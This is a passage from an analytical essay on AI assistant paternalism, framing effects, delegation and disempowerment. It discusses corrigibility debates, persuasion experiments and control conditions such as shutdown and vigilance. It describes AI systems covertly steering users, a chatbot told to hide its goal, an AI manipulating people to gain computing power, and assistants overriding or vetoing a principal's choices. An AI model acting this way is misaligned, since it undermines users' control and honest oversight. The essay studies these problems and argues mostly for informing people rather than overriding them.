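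Defenders of behavioural welfare economics, which Infante and colleagues criticised, reply that they don't need to assume an inner agent. *The econ within or the econ above* develops this reply by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. An economist can say that someone's preferences conflict, and ask what they would be if coherent, without claiming that a coherent agent is hidden inside that person. The philosopher Daniel Hausman had also questioned the critique. In their response, *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), Infante and colleagues acknowledged that he did not fully endorse the approach they had attacked.

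The structural reply deals with the charge of bad psychology, but a person can often make her preferences coherent in more than one way. The gambler whose choices about $30 and $45 contradicted each other could make them consistent by changing either one, so an assistant that corrected her would have to decide whether she had been too cautious the first time or too bold the second.

This limits what the 99.9% in the table can mean. There is a correct answer to whether Ruth knows the tax rules, but there may be several acceptable answers, or none, to whether she has departed from her purified preferences. A high score on the second question would show only that the assistant applies its designers' definition of a mistake consistently. Purification may still be possible when someone has a settled aim but chooses a bad way to pursue it, such as a person who wants only the cheapest car but forgets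 about fuel. Ruth, however, is deciding which of her aims should come first.

### Ways to stop the expansion

One way to limit soft paternalism is to fix the threshold of voluntariness so that it doesn't move as detection improves. Medical law uses a similar threshold, which is whether a patient is able to make a decision rather than whether the decision has any flaw. Arneson describes a stricter version he calls hard antipaternalism, which protects any choice a competent adult makes without coercion. He defends it only as a serious option, and compares it to national sovereignty, under which a country has the right to base its economic policy on delusions as long as it doesn't violate others' rights, and no neighbour may invade to correct its mistakes.

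Under this version, better detection gives the assistant no further grounds to intervene. But the assistant would also have to let a competent man eat arsenic he mistakes for salt, because no one is coercing him, and that would be absurd. Mill's bridge example suggests a narrow enough exception. The assistant may step in when someone doesn't know what they are doing and there is no time to tell them. Better detection might reveal more of these emergencies, but Ruth's case would not be one, because she knows she is selling her house and can listen to a warning.

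Another proposal is to interfere only with irreversible acts, which would cover the sale of the house but not the job. But blocking an act can also be irreversible, for example if the offer lapses. A rule that let the assistant block every irreversible decision would also let it stop people from marrying or having children.

Irreversibility is a better reason for a short delay than for a veto. Feinberg suggests that a soft paternalist might settle for temporary detention where a hard paternalist would want a ban. The assistant could wait until morning before putting the house on the market, tell Ruth that it is waiting, and ask whether she still wants to sell. If she was reacting to one bad evening, the delay would give her a chance to notice. If she still wants to sell, the delay has served its purpose, and repeating it every night would turn it into a veto. The assistant should also let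 her cancel the delay if waiting would lose her a buyer.

Prior consent would affect the assistant's authority more directly. Feinberg mentions Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast before he heard the Sirens. Ruth could likewise ask her assistant in advance to hold her back. It would then have her permission, which it lacks in this case.

For most choices, the best limit is the one Mill preferred, which is to inform people and let them decide. He thought the law could require sellers to label poisons, because a buyer "cannot wish not to know" that they are dangerous, but he opposed requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase. An assistant can likewise use everything it detects to advise Ruth without gaining any power to stop her. This won't prevent every bad decision, and Arneson would object that it gives too much weight to voluntary choice, since a person can choose voluntarily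 again and again and meet disaster each time. That harm is real, and it is greatest for people who are bad at choosing. But Ruth is entitled to risk a year that she may later wish she had spent at home.

Informing her has practical limits too. If the assistant mentioned all 749 defects, she would soon stop reading its warnings, including the one about the house. It has to choose a few to mention, and its choice will influence what she decides.

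## Can an assistant that foresees every reaction avoid steering its principal?

If the assistant informs Ruth instead of stopping her, it still has to choose the words. Suppose she has accepted the job but hasn't decided what to do about the house. An estate agent writes to say that a buyer is ready to sign tonight, and the assistant has to pass this on. It could ask, "There's a buyer at the full asking price. Shall I go ahead?" Or it could ask, "Shall I sell your parents' house tonight, or rent it out for a year and then decide?" Both questions are honest. The assistant correctly predicts that Ruth will agree to the sale with probability 0.9 if it asks the first question and 0.2 if it asks the second.

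The assistant largely chooses what happens to the house when it chooses what to ask Ruth, even if it doesn't care which way she decides. It has to word the question somehow, and if it said nothing, the buyer would leave and Ruth would keep the house by default.

A human secretary also has to choose words, but rarely knows what difference they will make. A secretary who asked the buyer question because it was shorter would have swayed Ruth by accident. The assistant can't call its influence accidental, because it knows the effect of each wording before it picks one.

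This is awkward for anyone who wants assistants to advise and principals to decide. An assistant that thought Ruth should keep the house could obey every instruction she gave and still get the outcome it favored four times in five. Anyone reading the record would see only that it asked and she answered. Her answer would also be poor evidence of what she wants, because it depends mostly on the question. In the off-switch game, by contrast, a person's answer is worth waiting for because it depends on how good the plan is for her.

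### Looking for a neutral question

The assistant could toss a coin to decide which question to ask. Ruth would then sell with probability ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.55. The assistant would no longer be choosing the outcome, but the coin would affect it more than anything about Ruth. Whoever writes the list of questions would also influence the outcome. If the list contained three variants of the buyer question and one rental question, the chance of a sale would rise to 0.725. Randomising stops an assistant from pushing thousands of decisions in the same direction, but it doesn't make any single decision more Ruth's own.

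Showing her both questions is better, because each reveals what the other leaves out, but one has to come first. Perhaps she would sell with probability 0.6 if the buyer question came first and 0.4 if the rental question did. That would cut the assistant's influence from 70 percentage points to 20, but the assistant could still predict which order made her more likely to sell. There are also other honest ways to describe the choice, such as one that mentions her cousin's need for somewhere to live. If the assistant showed her thirty versions, she would read only the first few, so their order would still matter.

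An assistant could give its principal a fair sample of the relevant facts. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, tested this idea in *The limits of corrigibility* (2018). By corrigibility he means, roughly, being helpful to users and keeping them in control. In his example, an ageing billionaire is deciding how to divide his money among his grandnephews, and asks his valet for the family photo albums. He won't have time to look through them all, so the valet could favour one grandnephew by putting flattering pictures of him on top. Armstrong thinks it would be much better to bring a representative selection, and better still to ask the billionaire what criteria he wants to use and choose photos relevant to those.

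However, the assistant has to choose what the cross-section represents. If Ruth's messages mention the leaking roof two hundred times and her parents' last Christmas there twice, a sample proportional to mentions will be nearly all about the roof. To weight the facts by importance instead, the assistant has to judge what is important to her.

Asking the principal for her criteria may not prevent steering, as Armstrong's example of a billionaire and his valet shows. The billionaire says he cares only whether his grandnephews are kind and considerate. The valet knows that he also values flattery and would admit it after a little gentle coaxing. It is unclear whether the valet should coax him, or should choose photos that show flattery even if the coaxing fails. The question is harder if the billionaire would admit the truth only under manipulative conversational techniques. Sticking to the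 stated criteria leaves out something the billionaire cares about, but going beyond them means acting on a prediction he has denied.

Another proposal is to use whichever wording the principal would endorse if they understood its effects. Armstrong's next variation raises a problem for this proposal. The billionaire is going senile and wants to decide as he would have in his prime, but he underestimates his decline and has a flawed picture of his younger self. The valet could follow the man as he is, as he was, or as he imagines he was, and these three might endorse different ways of presenting the photos. Ruth isn't senile, but her moods change. On an evening when she longs to be gone, she might endorse the buyer question because it makes selling easy. A year after selling, she might endorse it because she has made her peace with the sale. In either case, she would endorse the question because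 she favors selling, which doesn't show that the question was fair.

The remaining option is to ask her how she wants to be asked, for example with short questions or with questions that list the alternatives. But the assistant has to word this question too, and it can predict how she will respond to each wording. It could ask her how she wants this question worded, but then it would have to word that new question, and so on without end.

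The regress may be less damaging than it sounds. Suppose the assistant asks Ruth what kind of questions she prefers, and its wording can move the probability that she chooses short ones, and so gets the buyer question, from 0.35 to 0.65. The chance of a sale then moves from 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.35 = 0.445 to 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.65 = 0.655. The assistant's influence has fallen from 70 percentage points to 21, and one more step of the same kind would reduce it to about 6. But its influence falls only if Ruth has firmer views about how to be asked than about the house. Many people have never thought about how they like to be asked things, and an assistant could lead them as easily on that as on anything else.

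Asking early would help. If Ruth chose a format in January, before anyone had offered her a job, the assistant could hardly have worded the question to get her to sell her house in June. This safeguard works only if the assistant didn't foresee in January that she would face that decision.

### Asking the assistant what it is up to

Armstrong extended his doubts to cases where the person's values are still forming. The billionaire now wants to leave his money to a good charity and asks the valet to teach him what makes a charity good. The valet could focus on administrative costs, appeal to his emotions, or introduce him to effective altruism, a movement that compares charities by how much good each pound does. All three approaches fit the billionaire's vague ideas, and each would lead him to a different charity.

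An AI could learn a list of forbidden methods, such as threats, tricks and slanted information. Armstrong thinks the list would be pointless if the AI could bring anyone to the same place through a gentle and enjoyable hour of conversation. He concluded that one has to judge influence by where the person ends up, which requires knowing what they ought to have ended up valuing. (He inferred that corrigibility largely reduces to learning human values, which is a larger claim.)

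In the discussion below the essay, Paul Christiano proposed judging what the AI is trying to do instead. Suppose it is talking to him to make him value X. He could ask, "What are you trying to achieve in this conversation?" If it admitted its aim, he would tell it not to influence his beliefs in ways he doesn't endorse, and it would stop. If it gave a misleading answer, he could probe for inconsistencies, and it would need an elaborate set of lies to get past him. Christiano liked this test because he saw no unclear cases between an AI that answers honestly and one that lies this elaborately.

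Armstrong replied that there is some. The valet could truthfully answer that he was trying to "allow you to write your will to the best of your abilities".

Wei Dai's objection is more fundamental because the AI in his example hides nothing. It tells Christiano that he probably ought to value X and offers to set out the main arguments on both sides. But it slightly misunderstands moral philosophy, so it gives too much weight to some kinds of argument. It also tries hard to make the arguments easy to follow, which unintentionally makes them very convincing. Christiano could question it at length, get honest answers, and still end up believing something false.

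Christiano had described corrigibility as a "basin of attraction", meaning that if an AI is a little off, the user's corrections pull it back, as a ball rolls to the bottom of a bowl. Dai pointed out that once the user has come to believe in X, they no longer have any reason to correct the AI. If the AI is loyal to the user's original values, nothing then pulls it back to them. An AI loyal to the current user is still pulled toward that user's values, but it can change what those values are.

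Christiano accepted that the AI would change people's values, but he wanted it to do so only in the way they want, so that they would be no worse off than if they had reflected without it. He added that schooling, new kinds of work, weaker family ties and declining religion have all changed people's values without their approval, perhaps more than AI will. Dai answered that people often have only a vague idea of how they want their values to change, and that the AI's own tendencies would then determine the rest. Dai seems right about Ruth, who has a view about living in Singapore but probably none about how her assistant should influence that view.

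Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, distinguished cases by the valet's motive. The valet has an ulterior motive if he steers the billionaire towards administrative costs because that makes charities easier for the valet to compare, but he is trying to help if he does it because the billionaire has always been frugal. Ideally, Shah would have the AI list the ways it could persuade the billionaire and ask which he would endorse.

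Motive distinguishes an assistant that wants a commission from one that doesn't. But it can't rule out an assistant that asks the rental question to help Ruth, believing she will be happier if she keeps the house. Christiano's test handles this case better, because the assistant's honest answer to "Why did you put it that way?" would be "So that you would rent."

An experiment on political persuasion suggests that such an answer would weaken the influence without removing it. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. It moved their views by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. Telling people clearly that they were talking to an AI made no real difference (13.1 points), since nearly all of them had already realised. When the researchers also showed people the chatbot's instructions,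 including the order to hide its goal, the shift fell to 6.3 points. Seeing that order may have caused some of the fall, so an assistant that admitted to a kindly purpose might lose less influence.

### How strong is the influence?

The 0.9 and 0.2 are invented, but machines can change people's minds. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with several groups of human persuaders in nearly 19,000 conversations. On British policy questions, the models moved people 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did. The 56 debaters included four world champions, and they had chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing. In another test, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised donations by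 about 21 pence compared with an unrelated conversation, while talking to a canvasser raised them by about 7 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, whereas the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Conversations with more checkable claims tended to be more persuasive, and accurate and inaccurate claims worked about equally well. People could barely tell which persuaders were making things up. So an assistant that gave Ruth every fact it had, trying to be scrupulous, could sway her a good deal toward whichever view most of those facts supported.

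These effects fade. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. Persuasion also works less well when it is covert. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave some of 3,160 participants a chatbot that covertly argued against the participant's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for a single openly persuasive conversation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no evidence that the strong effects in studies have carried over to the real world.

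That is reassuring about elections, where a persuader has to find voters, hold their attention and change their opinions until polling day. It is less reassuring about Ruth, who consults her assistant by choice. The assistant needs only one answer on one evening, and the house will still belong to somebody else even if the influence wears off by spring.

The buyer question also works differently from the chatbots. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses their judgment by deceiving them. The buyer question contains neither deception nor an argument for selling that Ruth could examine. Its effect comes from what she is left to think of for herself, so the persuasion experiments can't show how large that effect would be.

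An assistant may steer its principal even if it says little and keeps its predictions to itself. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* suggests that merely knowing that a prediction exists can change what people do. It reports four studies, with 1,305 participants, based on Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle about choosing when something has already predicted your choice. In the main task, box A held $1 and box B held either $3 or nothing. Participants could take both boxes or only box B. The researchers told them that an AI had put $3 in box B if it had predicted they would take only that box, and had otherwise left it empty, but did not reveal the prediction. Since the contents were already fixed, taking both boxes always paid a dollar more than taking only box B.

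In one study, 41% of participants nevertheless gave up the certain dollar when they believed an AI had made the prediction, compared with 26% when a random wheel had filled the box. Across two studies, telling participants that an AI had made the prediction multiplied the odds of giving up the dollar by 3.39, although no AI had predicted anything. In a set of imagined everyday choices, such as a job interview, 27% made the equivalent choice if an AI had made a prediction, 37% if a human expert had, and 11% if nobody had.

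These people had a reason to care about the prediction, because it decided what was in the box. Ruth's happiness in Singapore doesn't depend in that way on her assistant's forecast, so the effect on her might be much smaller. But she knows the assistant predicts her reactions, and she may wonder what its silence means.

### Can designers remove the incentive to steer?

Researchers have tried to define unwanted influence precisely enough to train against it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) starts from the standard model of an AI that maximises reward over a series of steps. It adds a variable, θ, for the person's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The reward for the same event can vary with θ, and the AI's actions can change θ.

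In their example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If the AI shows him one, he rates it −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each later one +100. Over three steps, converting him scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 and leaving him alone scores 0, so an AI that maximises the total of his ratings will convert him. Bob would object to this before the change and approve of it afterwards, and no behaviour is best by both standards.

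Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives that designers might give such an AI.

| Objective | How the AI scores what it does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | By the person's view at each moment | It pays to make people easier to please |
| Final | By the person's view at the end | The person's earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial | By the person's view at the start | It can lock people into views they would have outgrown |
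| Natural shifts | By the views they would have come to hold without the AI | It can't help them improve on those views, and may still influence them badly |
| Constrained | By the view at each moment, if views develop as they would have without the AI | Often it can do nothing |
| Myopic | By the next step only | It still rewards quick tricks such as clickbait |
| Privileged | By one set of preferences that designers consider correct | Somebody has to choose that set |
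| Unambiguous | Acts only if every view the person might come to hold approves | Often it can do nothing |

An assistant following the initial objective, which might look like the respectful choice, might urge Ruth to stay in Singapore out of faithfulness to her lifelong wish, long after she wanted to come home. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar case, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. An AI faithful to his starting ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

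They define an AI as influencing someone if the person's state of mind develops differently than it would have if the AI had done nothing. Ruth would never hear about the buyer if her assistant did nothing, so the buyer question, the rental question and even the plainest possible notice would all count as influence. The definition therefore can't identify which of them is neutral. The mathematics also can't always distinguish good influence from bad, since a patient who dreads therapy and is later glad of it could produce the same numbers as Bob.

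A different approach lets the AI influence people but gives it no reason to. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call parts of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say how they should be and easy for a motivated agent to do harm by changing them. Their method scores each action as if the delicate part would develop as it does under some default. In their example, a robot is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point. A short cut earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the robot could shove that person into the river. An ordinary robot would do so to earn the extra points. A robot trained by this method calculates as if the person will stay put whatever it does, so it has nothing to gain by shoving and takes the long way.

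The method would treat Ruth's answer as delicate. Suppose her assistant's provider earns 100 from a sale. Ordinarily, the buyer question would be worth 90 and the rental question 20. If the assistant assumes that she will agree with probability 0.5 however it asks, both are worth 50, and the commission gives it no reason to prefer either. But it still has to ask one of them, and if it breaks the tie by choosing the shorter question, it asks about the buyer and Ruth still sells nine times in ten.

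Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their agent may affect the delicate part without intending to. They tested the method on a simulated system that recommended articles to users whose tastes shifted towards whatever they saw. Removing the incentive to change tastes slowed the drift, but even random recommendations caused some. The method is safe only where the delicate part is "stable", meaning that unmotivated behaviour is unlikely to harm it. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people hear arguments from many sides. An answer that changes from 0.9 to 0.2 with the wording is very unstable.

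Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, set three conditions on an AI's behavior, regardless of its intentions. In their example, a chatbot has learned to keep people talking for as long as possible. Under their conditions, the chatbot must shut down when the user asks. It must leave the user "vigilant", meaning that the user asks for shutdown whenever continuing would be worse for them than stopping. And stopping it must never leave the user worse off than a neutral baseline, so that it can't protect itself by becoming indispensable. They proved that an AI meeting all three conditions benefits the user on balance.

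Carey and Everitt's conditions rule out threats and lies told to avoid shutdown, but leave room for other influence. They point out that an AI could cure cancer and also manipulate people into giving it more computing power, as long as the total effect was good enough that nobody should switch it off. The conditions would likewise allow an assistant that had run Ruth's life well for ten years to slant a question about her house. Checking for vigilance also requires knowing what is truly good for the user, and a designer who knew that could instead build an AI to pursue it.

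One idea in their paper does help with framing. They test whether someone is really in control by asking what would happen if that person wanted something else. Suppose that, for all anyone knows, Ruth is equally likely to want to sell the house or to keep it after thinking it over. The assistant can then ask how she would answer each question in either case. The plain question in the table sets out both options and what she would give up with each. All the figures are invented.

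| Question | Agrees to sell, if she would want to sell on reflection | Agrees to sell, if she would want to keep it | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | 95% | 85% | 90% |
| Rental | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| Plain | 80% | 25% | 52.5% |

The buyer and rental questions are bad because two people who want opposite things would answer them nearly the same way. The plain question is better because its answer depends much more on who is answering. Its average is close to the coin toss's 55%, but the two people's answers differ by 55 points with the plain question and would differ by only 15 with the coin. By this standard, a fair question needn't split the answers evenly. If nearly everyone like Ruth would want to sell on reflection, nearly everyone should say yes.

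### Foreseen and intended influence

People usually distinguish what someone intends from what they foresee. A doctor who gives a dying patient enough morphine to relieve the pain may foresee that it will shorten the patient's life without intending that it should. Similarly, an assistant that asks the buyer question because the question is short foresees that Ruth will probably sell, but it may not be aiming for a sale.

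This distinction holds even if the assistant's foresight is perfect. To find out whether an assistant intends to steer Ruth, one can ask whether it would still have asked the buyer question if it had predicted that the question would make her likely to keep the house. An assistant that always uses the shortest wording would have, because the forecast played no part in its choice, but one that wants her to sell would have switched to the rental question. Engineers could run this test on software by giving it altered forecasts, which nobody can do with a human valet.

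Perfect foresight does take away most of the excuse for side effects. We tend to forgive them because people didn't expect them, weren't sure of them or couldn't easily have avoided them. Ruth's assistant is sure of them and could avoid them by writing one more sentence. Even people who think it permissible to cause a foreseen harm generally require a good enough reason, as the doctor has for causing the patient pain. Saving Ruth five seconds of reading isn't a good enough reason to shift her chance of selling her parents' house by 70 percentage points.

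This conflicts with the method that Farquhar and colleagues propose. An assistant that ignores its effect on Ruth's answer can't notice that its habit of brevity is leading her to sell her house. To correct the habit, it has to consider that effect, which also enables it to steer her towards a particular answer. A reasonable compromise would let it use its forecasts to find the question whose answer depends most on what she wants, but not to favour either answer. It would still be influencing her deliberately, as a good interviewer does, but the test with altered forecasts could check that it wasn't seeking a particular reply.

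This works only if Ruth has a settled preference about selling the house, and she may not. If she doesn't, any wording the assistant chooses, however careful, will partly shape her answer. The assistant could tell her that she would probably say yes if it asked one way and no if it asked another. She might then decide that she isn't ready to sell.

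## What if the principal wants the assistant to decide?

Suppose Ruth hears both versions of the question, can't tell which answer is really hers, and says to her assistant, "You know me better than I do. You decide." If the assistant then keeps the house, it is doing what she asked, so it isn't overriding her. One could argue that this resolves the whole problem, because people will hand their decisions over as assistants get better at prediction, and prediction and instruction will stop conflicting.

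People are entitled to hand decisions over, but "Ruth let the assistant decide" could mean several things. She might ask it to make one choice, give it standing permission to make choices of some type, or order it in advance to ignore what she says later. She might also gradually come to rely on it for everything without ever having chosen to. In each case, Ruth may disagree with her earlier wishes once she is living with the result, and the assistant needs to know whether to obey her earlier or later wishes.

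### One choice, or a standing permission

If Ruth asks the assistant to choose between selling and renting, her most recent instruction governs until the choice takes effect. If the assistant decides to rent and Ruth says the next morning that she wants to sell, it should sell, even if it predicts that she will regret taking the decision back. Once a tenant has signed the lease, Ruth's earlier decision to let the assistant choose stands. The choice to rent is hers because she delegated it, and regretting it later doesn't show that anyone took the decision from her.

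She also has to say what the assistant should aim at. "You decide" might mean "choose what I'd choose if I weren't so tired" or "choose whatever I'll regret least", and in her case the two may lead to different choices. If the assistant picks the aim for her, it makes a larger decision than the one she gave it.

A standing permission can also become outdated. "Book any flight under £500" may suit Ruth in January but annoy her by June. *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026), a study of 448 software developers, shows how such limits shift. The developers drew one line for letting AI produce work and another for letting it decide on their behalf. Their accountability for a task predicted where they drew the first line, while the task's demands and how far they identified with it predicted the second. Experience with AI and tolerance for risk also affected how much autonomy they accepted.

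Ruth's silence about an old permission is weak evidence that she still agrees with it, especially if she has forgotten giving it. The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) recommends that any delegation of decisions to AI be explicit and intended, and in general not secret. The assistant should therefore ask Ruth before making a choice she probably never imagined when she gave the permission, such as selling a house she had only allowed it to look after.

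### Ordering the assistant not to listen

Philosophers and psychiatrists call an order like the one Odysseus gave his crew a Ulysses contract, after his Roman name. The best-known real example is the self-binding directive, a type of psychiatric advance directive. A woman with bipolar disorder may know from experience that when mania begins she feels wonderful, spends her savings and refuses treatment. While she is well, she writes down what treatment she wants in a crisis. In a self-binding directive, she also asks doctors to treat her over her objections once she shows the warning signs she has listed. Dutch law provides for such directives, but many legal systems don't.

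There are good reasons to follow her earlier wishes. Mania impairs her judgment, and she knows from experience what it does to her. When the episode ends, the woman who wrote the directive will have to pay the debts. The hardest cases come early in an episode, when she refuses treatment but would still pass a legal test of her capacity to decide. If doctors wait until she fails the test, the damage she wanted to prevent may already have happened, but treating her sooner means forcing treatment on someone who can still decide for herself.

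Suppose Ruth told her assistant in January, "If I ever try to sell this house, don't let me." In June, calm and well informed, she tells it to accept an offer. The assistant should obey her June instruction. She isn't ill, she had never faced an offer like this in January, and there is no reason to expect her January outlook to return. The January order was also a promise only to herself. The person who receives a promise can release the person who made it, so Ruth can release herself.

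Sometimes, though, it is reasonable to hold a competent adult to an earlier order. GAMSTOP, the British self-exclusion scheme for online gambling, lets people block themselves from licensed sites for a fixed period that they can't cut short. This seems acceptable because the exclusion covers one familiar temptation and has an end date. Ruth could arrange something similar by telling her assistant to wait three days before acting on any instruction to sell. She might resent the delay in June, but she could still decide to sell when it ended, whereas a permanent ban would take that decision away from her.

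Self-binding is more attractive with an accurate assistant, since it might notice the dangerous mood before Ruth does. But the assistant also has to judge whether the mood has arrived. Doctors can check for signs the patient listed, such as several nights without sleep. If Ruth's order says only "ignore me when I'm not myself", the assistant could treat any instruction it disagrees with as proof that she isn't. She would do better to name a trigger that somebody else could check, such as an instruction given after midnight.

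### Drifting into dependence

In the last case, Ruth never chooses to hand her decisions over to the assistant, so there is no earlier choice to respect. She asks it about restaurants, then about awkward emails, then about her friends, and after some years she makes no decision without it.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from December 2025. They consider a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments aren't true to her values, or her actions don't fit those values. In their example, someone who values a forest is too busy to comment on a plan to clear it, so she has an AI write the comment. If the comment misstates her position, she is disempowered, even though she was able to write it herself.

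Because transcripts rarely show what a person values, the study mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. A small Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a larger one rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each of the three dimensions. Severe potential for distorted action, for instance, meant a user was handing over many decisions in several areas of life, and some users asked whether to shower or eat first.

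Severe cases were rare. The most common type, in which the AI might severely distort someone's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The rates for value judgments and actions were lower, but still above one in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential of any type was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than in those about software (below 1%). Signs that someone had actually acted against their values appeared in 0.018% of all conversations. Some had sent a partner or relative a message Claude drafted, then wrote things like "it wasn't me".

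These rates are rough. The larger model's ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale, being one level off can mean confusing moderate with severe. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would account for about two thirds of the 0.076%. The study also examined each conversation separately, so it could not track one person's growing dependence over months.

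Users' ratings are more worrying. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or down, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received more approval than average. So did conversations in which people had apparently adopted false beliefs. Approval was below average where people had acted against their values, but this is partly because regret was one of the signs used to identify those cases. If Ruth is pleased with how much her assistant decides, that is weak evidence that the arrangement is good for her. Training an assistant on such ratings might also encourage dependence, although one of Anthropic's preference models, tested on 360 artificial prompts, neither encouraged nor discouraged it much.

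Sharma and colleagues don't regard deference as harmful in itself, since adults sometimes choose to give others authority over them. But under their definition, if an assistant as accurate as Ruth's ran her whole life exactly as her values require and told her the truth about everything, she would not count as disempowered, even though she never decided anything. Their rating scheme would still flag her conversations as severe. They also say that each person must discover their values for themselves, so their definition seems to leave out something they care about.

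People soon begin following an AI's advice. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o, now an old model, for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, and two to three weeks later 75.6% of these said they had followed its advice. Even for high-stakes advice, the rate was above 60%. Giving the model personal information about the user raised the overall rate from 73.6% to 77.7%. In the long run, the people who discussed personal issues had no better well-being than a control group who had chatted about hobbies. But 59.5% of the control group also said they had followed the chatbot's advice, so much of the effect may be ordinary agreeableness about small suggestions. And in an experiment cited in *Tailored to you* (2026), few people adopted an AI's moral advice when it came with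 bad justifications.

If Ruth has drifted into dependence and wants her decisions back, the assistant should return them at once, even if she makes some of them badly at first. If she says she is happy as she is, the assistant should respect that too, but with less confidence, because she may no longer have a clear idea of what making her own decisions would be like.

### Losing agency or losing autonomy

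Ruth could avoid all this by refusing AI help, but the Oxford philosopher Philipp Koralus argues in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) that refusing has a downside too. He thinks modern life presents people with more choices than they can handle, and that AI will add to them. People who refuse help risk losing agency, the ability to act effectively, especially when they compete with others who accept it. People who accept help risk losing autonomy, because the priorities that shape their lives come less and less from themselves, a result he calls "autocomplete for life".

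His proposed solution is an assistant that asks questions, as Socrates did. He counts a change of mind as your own if it helps you towards a judgment that would survive an appropriate range of questions, whoever raised them. He calls holding such a judgment "erotetic equilibrium", from the Greek word for a question. Someone ordering dinner on an app in a hurry might choose fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby, and would choose the same after long thought. If the app shows a large banner of today's most popular dishes, they may order one of those instead for fear of missing out. That reason wouldn't survive reflection, so the banner has led them away from their own judgment.

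Koralus compares a good assistant to a philosophy tutor, who makes sure students face the main questions about a subject without trying to convert them. Ruth's assistant might ask whether she would still sell if she could never buy the house back, and whom she expects to see on Sundays in Singapore. Koralus also wants people to own and control their assistants, with strong privacy, so that no company or government can steer everyone at once.

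Koralus acknowledges that questions can manipulate people too, so he requires the assistant itself to be seeking the truth. He also grants that no inquiry can completely settle which questions are appropriate. An assistant that foresees Ruth's reactions could therefore pick, from a hundred fair questions, the five most likely to keep her at home, which is the framing problem again. A tutor's opinions also influence which questions students hear, but students can go to another tutor, whereas Ruth has relied on the same assistant for ten years. And if both going and staying would hold up under questioning, the method doesn't determine which she should choose.

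Questions also take time, which an overwhelmed person lacks. Koralus replies that people needn't go looking for questions, only respond to them when they arise, and can arrange their surroundings so that easy choices tend to be good ones. For example, someone who stocks the fridge with care can eat whatever is in it. But nobody can prepare for a decision like emigrating in this way. When Ruth says "You decide", she may be asking for the questions to stop. The assistant could then ask only a couple about the delegation itself, such as what it should aim for and when she would want the decision back.

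### What reliance does to a person's abilities

To take a decision back from the assistant, Ruth has to be able to make it herself. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) divides a person's autonomy in a particular domain into two parts. Skilled competence is the ability to make informed judgments in that domain, and authentic value-formation is the ability to form values and preferences that are genuinely one's own.

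Losing a skill can be worthwhile. Buijsman and colleagues accept that a programmer may lose some ability to write code alone and still produce better code with AI. Sharma and colleagues make the same point about people who can no longer navigate by the stars because they have GPS. A change in values is harder to notice and undo than the loss of a skill. Buijsman and colleagues describe an experiment in which people wrote about whether social media is good for society, with help from an AI that favoured one side. Their writing and the opinions they later gave both moved towards that side. Only 10% noticed the bias when it matched their own view, and 30% when it didn't.

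The best evidence about skills comes from schoolwork. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute sessions, teachers reviewed a mathematics topic, then students practised and took an exam without help. The researchers randomly assigned classes to practise with their books alone, with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, or with a tutoring version that had the correct solutions and gave hints without revealing the answers.

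| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score without help |
|---|---|---|
| Books only | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Ordinary chatbot | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| Tutoring version | 64.5% | 31.7% |

The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%. The tutoring version more than doubled practice scores, and its small effect on exam scores could easily be due to chance. Bastani and colleagues think students used the ordinary chatbot as a crutch, often just asking it for the answer. That chatbot was right only about half the time, but its mistakes didn't seem to be the main reason for the lower exam scores. The students who used it did not think they had learned less.

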